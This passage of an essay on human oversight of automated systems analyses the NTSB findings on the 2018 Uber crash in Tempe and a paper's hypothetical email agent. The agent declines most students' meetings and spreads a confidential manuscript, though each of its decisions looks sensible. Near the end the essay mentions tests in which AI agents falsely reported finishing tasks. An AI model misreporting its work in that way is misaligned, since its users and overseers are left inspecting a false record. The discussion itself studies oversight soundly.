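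Distributed responsibility solves a different part of the problem. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* rejects the idea that holding one person more responsible leaves less responsibility for the rest. If the person using an AI system and the firm that supplied it both had a duty to guard against some harm, each owes a full account of it. The paper calls this strict moral answerability. It applies even to people who did nothing wrong, because they had an earlier chance to take precautions. It leads to blame only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

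On this account, the engineer, the operator and the manager might each owe a full explanation of the spill, and none could avoid giving one by blaming the others. This would help narrow the responsibility gap, but an explanation after the spill does not help anyone close the valve during it. The paper also analyzes only a single person overseeing AI agents, and says that extending the analysis to several people who share oversight needs further work.

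### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving system to a Volvo SUV, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat alone in the car to supervise it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the last few seconds:

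| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 1.2 | The system determines that a collision is imminent |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The system also classified Herzberg as an unknown object and as a cyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it never predicted her path correctly. By the time it detected the danger, it could not avoid her within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator instead. Braking at an assumed 7 metres per second squared slows a car by nearly 16 mph every second, so this choice could have greatly affected the force of the impact.

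#### What each property looked like

Uber had set an explicit technical domain by limiting self-driving to mapped routes, and the car was on its second lap of one, an 11.2-mile loop. But Fortune (2019) reports that the NTSB found the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The strip between the carriageways had a brick pattern that looked like a path, and four signs telling people not to cross, which suggests that the city expected some to try. The car stayed within its domain throughout. The fault was in how Uber had defined the domain, and Arizona had no safety-focused approval process that might have caught it.

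The car's representation of Herzberg was wrong, but the operator seems to have understood the car adequately. The NTSB ruled out the operator's experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. Uber understood its operators less well. It designed the system on the assumption that they would be watching the road, and it rarely reviewed the footage from the camera facing them.

The operator had the authority to take over, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. Uber had made attention harder to sustain by removing the second operator from its test cars. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing their functions.

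Investigators could trace events backward in detail, using cameras, driving data and phone records to reconstruct what the car and operator had done almost to the hundredth of a second. Forward traceability was weaker, at least among managers, since the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of complacency.

The Tempe case is therefore not a clear example of the properties being split between different people. On paper, the operator knew the system, could take control and was on record as its supervisor. But she was not paying attention when she needed to, and a check of her training, the car's controls and its cameras would have missed this.

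#### Conflict or absence

Most of what went wrong was that safeguards were missing. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in the car, monitored operators' attention in real time, and made Volvo's warning and braking available while Uber's own system was driving. Nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that any of these changes weakened another property. Uber also said that its later software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune. If the company's claim is right, a more capable system would have protected her even with an inattentive operator.

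One of Uber's earlier decisions looks more like the change at the chemical plant. The company installed a tablet for monitoring the system and moved from two operators to one. The NTSB found that the tablet made the task less complex, while removing the second operator put greater demands on the remaining operator and took away a safeguard. Someone who assessed only the tablet would have recorded an improvement. But Uber could have kept both the tablet and the second operator, so the conflict was probably between control and cost, not between two of the properties.

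Complacency is a better candidate for a real conflict, because a car that usually drives well gives its operator less reason to watch. The NTSB describes the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency. One crash is not enough to tell how much the automation contributed to her distraction and how much she would have looked at a phone anyway.

#### Who answered for it

Prosecutors declined to charge Uber and charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor said her one job was to watch the road.

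The two sides also disagreed about what she was looking at. The authorities said she was watching a television programme on her phone. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone. If the lawyers were right, the company had given her a second task that competed with the first, which would strengthen the case that she was unable to do what she was responsible for.

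The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and US law keeps its reports out of civil suits for damages. The investigation traced the crash to many people's decisions, but only Vasquez, the operator, was convicted. This partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, although Vasquez probably could have monitored the road.

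### Good decisions that add up to a bad week

At Tempe, control failed within seconds, but a user can also lose control of an AI agent that works for days, even if no single decision looks wrong. In an example from *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence. It declines meetings when she is busy or the topic seems minor. Students tend to ask at short notice, so their requests often conflict with earlier commitments, and over a week the agent turns away many of the people she is supposed to supervise.

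Suppose a teacher's AI agent receives 50 requests, 10 of them from students, and declines 8 from students and 4 from other people. It has turned down 80% of the students' requests and 10% of the rest. If she reviewed any one of the eight student refusals, she would find a sensible reason for it. The agent has acted on her proximal reasons, such as keeping an appointment, but has failed to act on a distal one, her commitment to her students.

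This agent could score well on every property if each decision were checked separately. It did only what she allowed, understood each request, logged every refusal and let her reverse any of them. In a second example from the paper, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to several correspondents. It has a reason for each email, but together the emails circulate confidential work more widely than she would accept.

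The paper's remedy is a "normative agenda", which the user writes before the agent starts. It states what the agent is for, what it may do, which values it should weigh and when it must ask. The user then looks for patterns in what the agent has done and revises the agenda. For this to work, the agenda has to preserve the reasons behind its rules, people have to be able to read the agent's record across many actions, and revisions have to take effect promptly. These requirements depend on each other. If the first two hold but revisions never reach the agent, the user can see what went wrong but can't correct it.

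In the paper, the user's roles determine which distal reasons count, so the group leader's duty to her students counts even if she forgot to write it down. This is also the paper's answer to Veluwenkamp's worry that if reasons apply to everyone, we cannot tell whose reasons a system is tracking. The leader's role makes these reasons hers in particular. This answer works only if there is a user with a suitable role.

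The paper is a philosophical argument, and its secretary is a hypothetical example. Looking for patterns takes time, so students turned away in the first week would miss their meetings before a pattern emerged. The paper also acknowledges that agendas and inspection records could become "oversight theatre". It cites tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. A user who relied on such reports would be inspecting a false record. The paper concludes that organisations should postpone high-risk uses of such agents until they can meet its requirements.

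### The reply that the properties are not a checklist

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues could fairly say that these objections apply to a checklist, which they never proposed. They call the properties "constructive as well as open" and leave how much is enough to an analysis of the particular situation. Such an analysis could identify the slower override at the plant and the operators' fading knowledge. Before the Tempe crash, analysts might have asked whether one person could stay alert on a route where the software could not deal with jaywalkers. That question concerns the domain, representation and authority properties together.

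This is a good defence of using the properties to find problems, but it does not support the general claim that improving one or more of them yields more control. That claim is plausible only if losses on the other properties do not outweigh the gain, and if the people who have the understanding, authority and awareness can combine them in time. A designer therefore cannot rely on the claim without examining the whole system. The authors also do not explain how to judge a change that improves one property and worsens another.

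The simulator study by George and colleagues shows how the properties might be measured together. Each driver rated aspects of three properties after the same drive, so the ratings can show whether the properties occur together in one person. Someone could also use the published data to check how often a good average conceals one very low rating. But the researchers kept the domain the same throughout, and left out questions about workload and situation awareness to spare the participants. They also warn that designs requiring more intervention might make drivers feel more responsible but could conflict with safety.

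Another approach is to test control directly. The chemical plant could stage an unannounced fault before and after it changes the override, and record how long the people on shift take to stop it, whether they understood what they were doing, and whether the log shows who decided. Suppose a spill would begin 30 seconds after the fault. If the staff took 20 seconds to stop it before the change and 55 seconds afterwards, the company would know that it had lost control of that kind of fault, even if its log had improved. The drill would not show whether staff could stop faults that nobody thought to stage.
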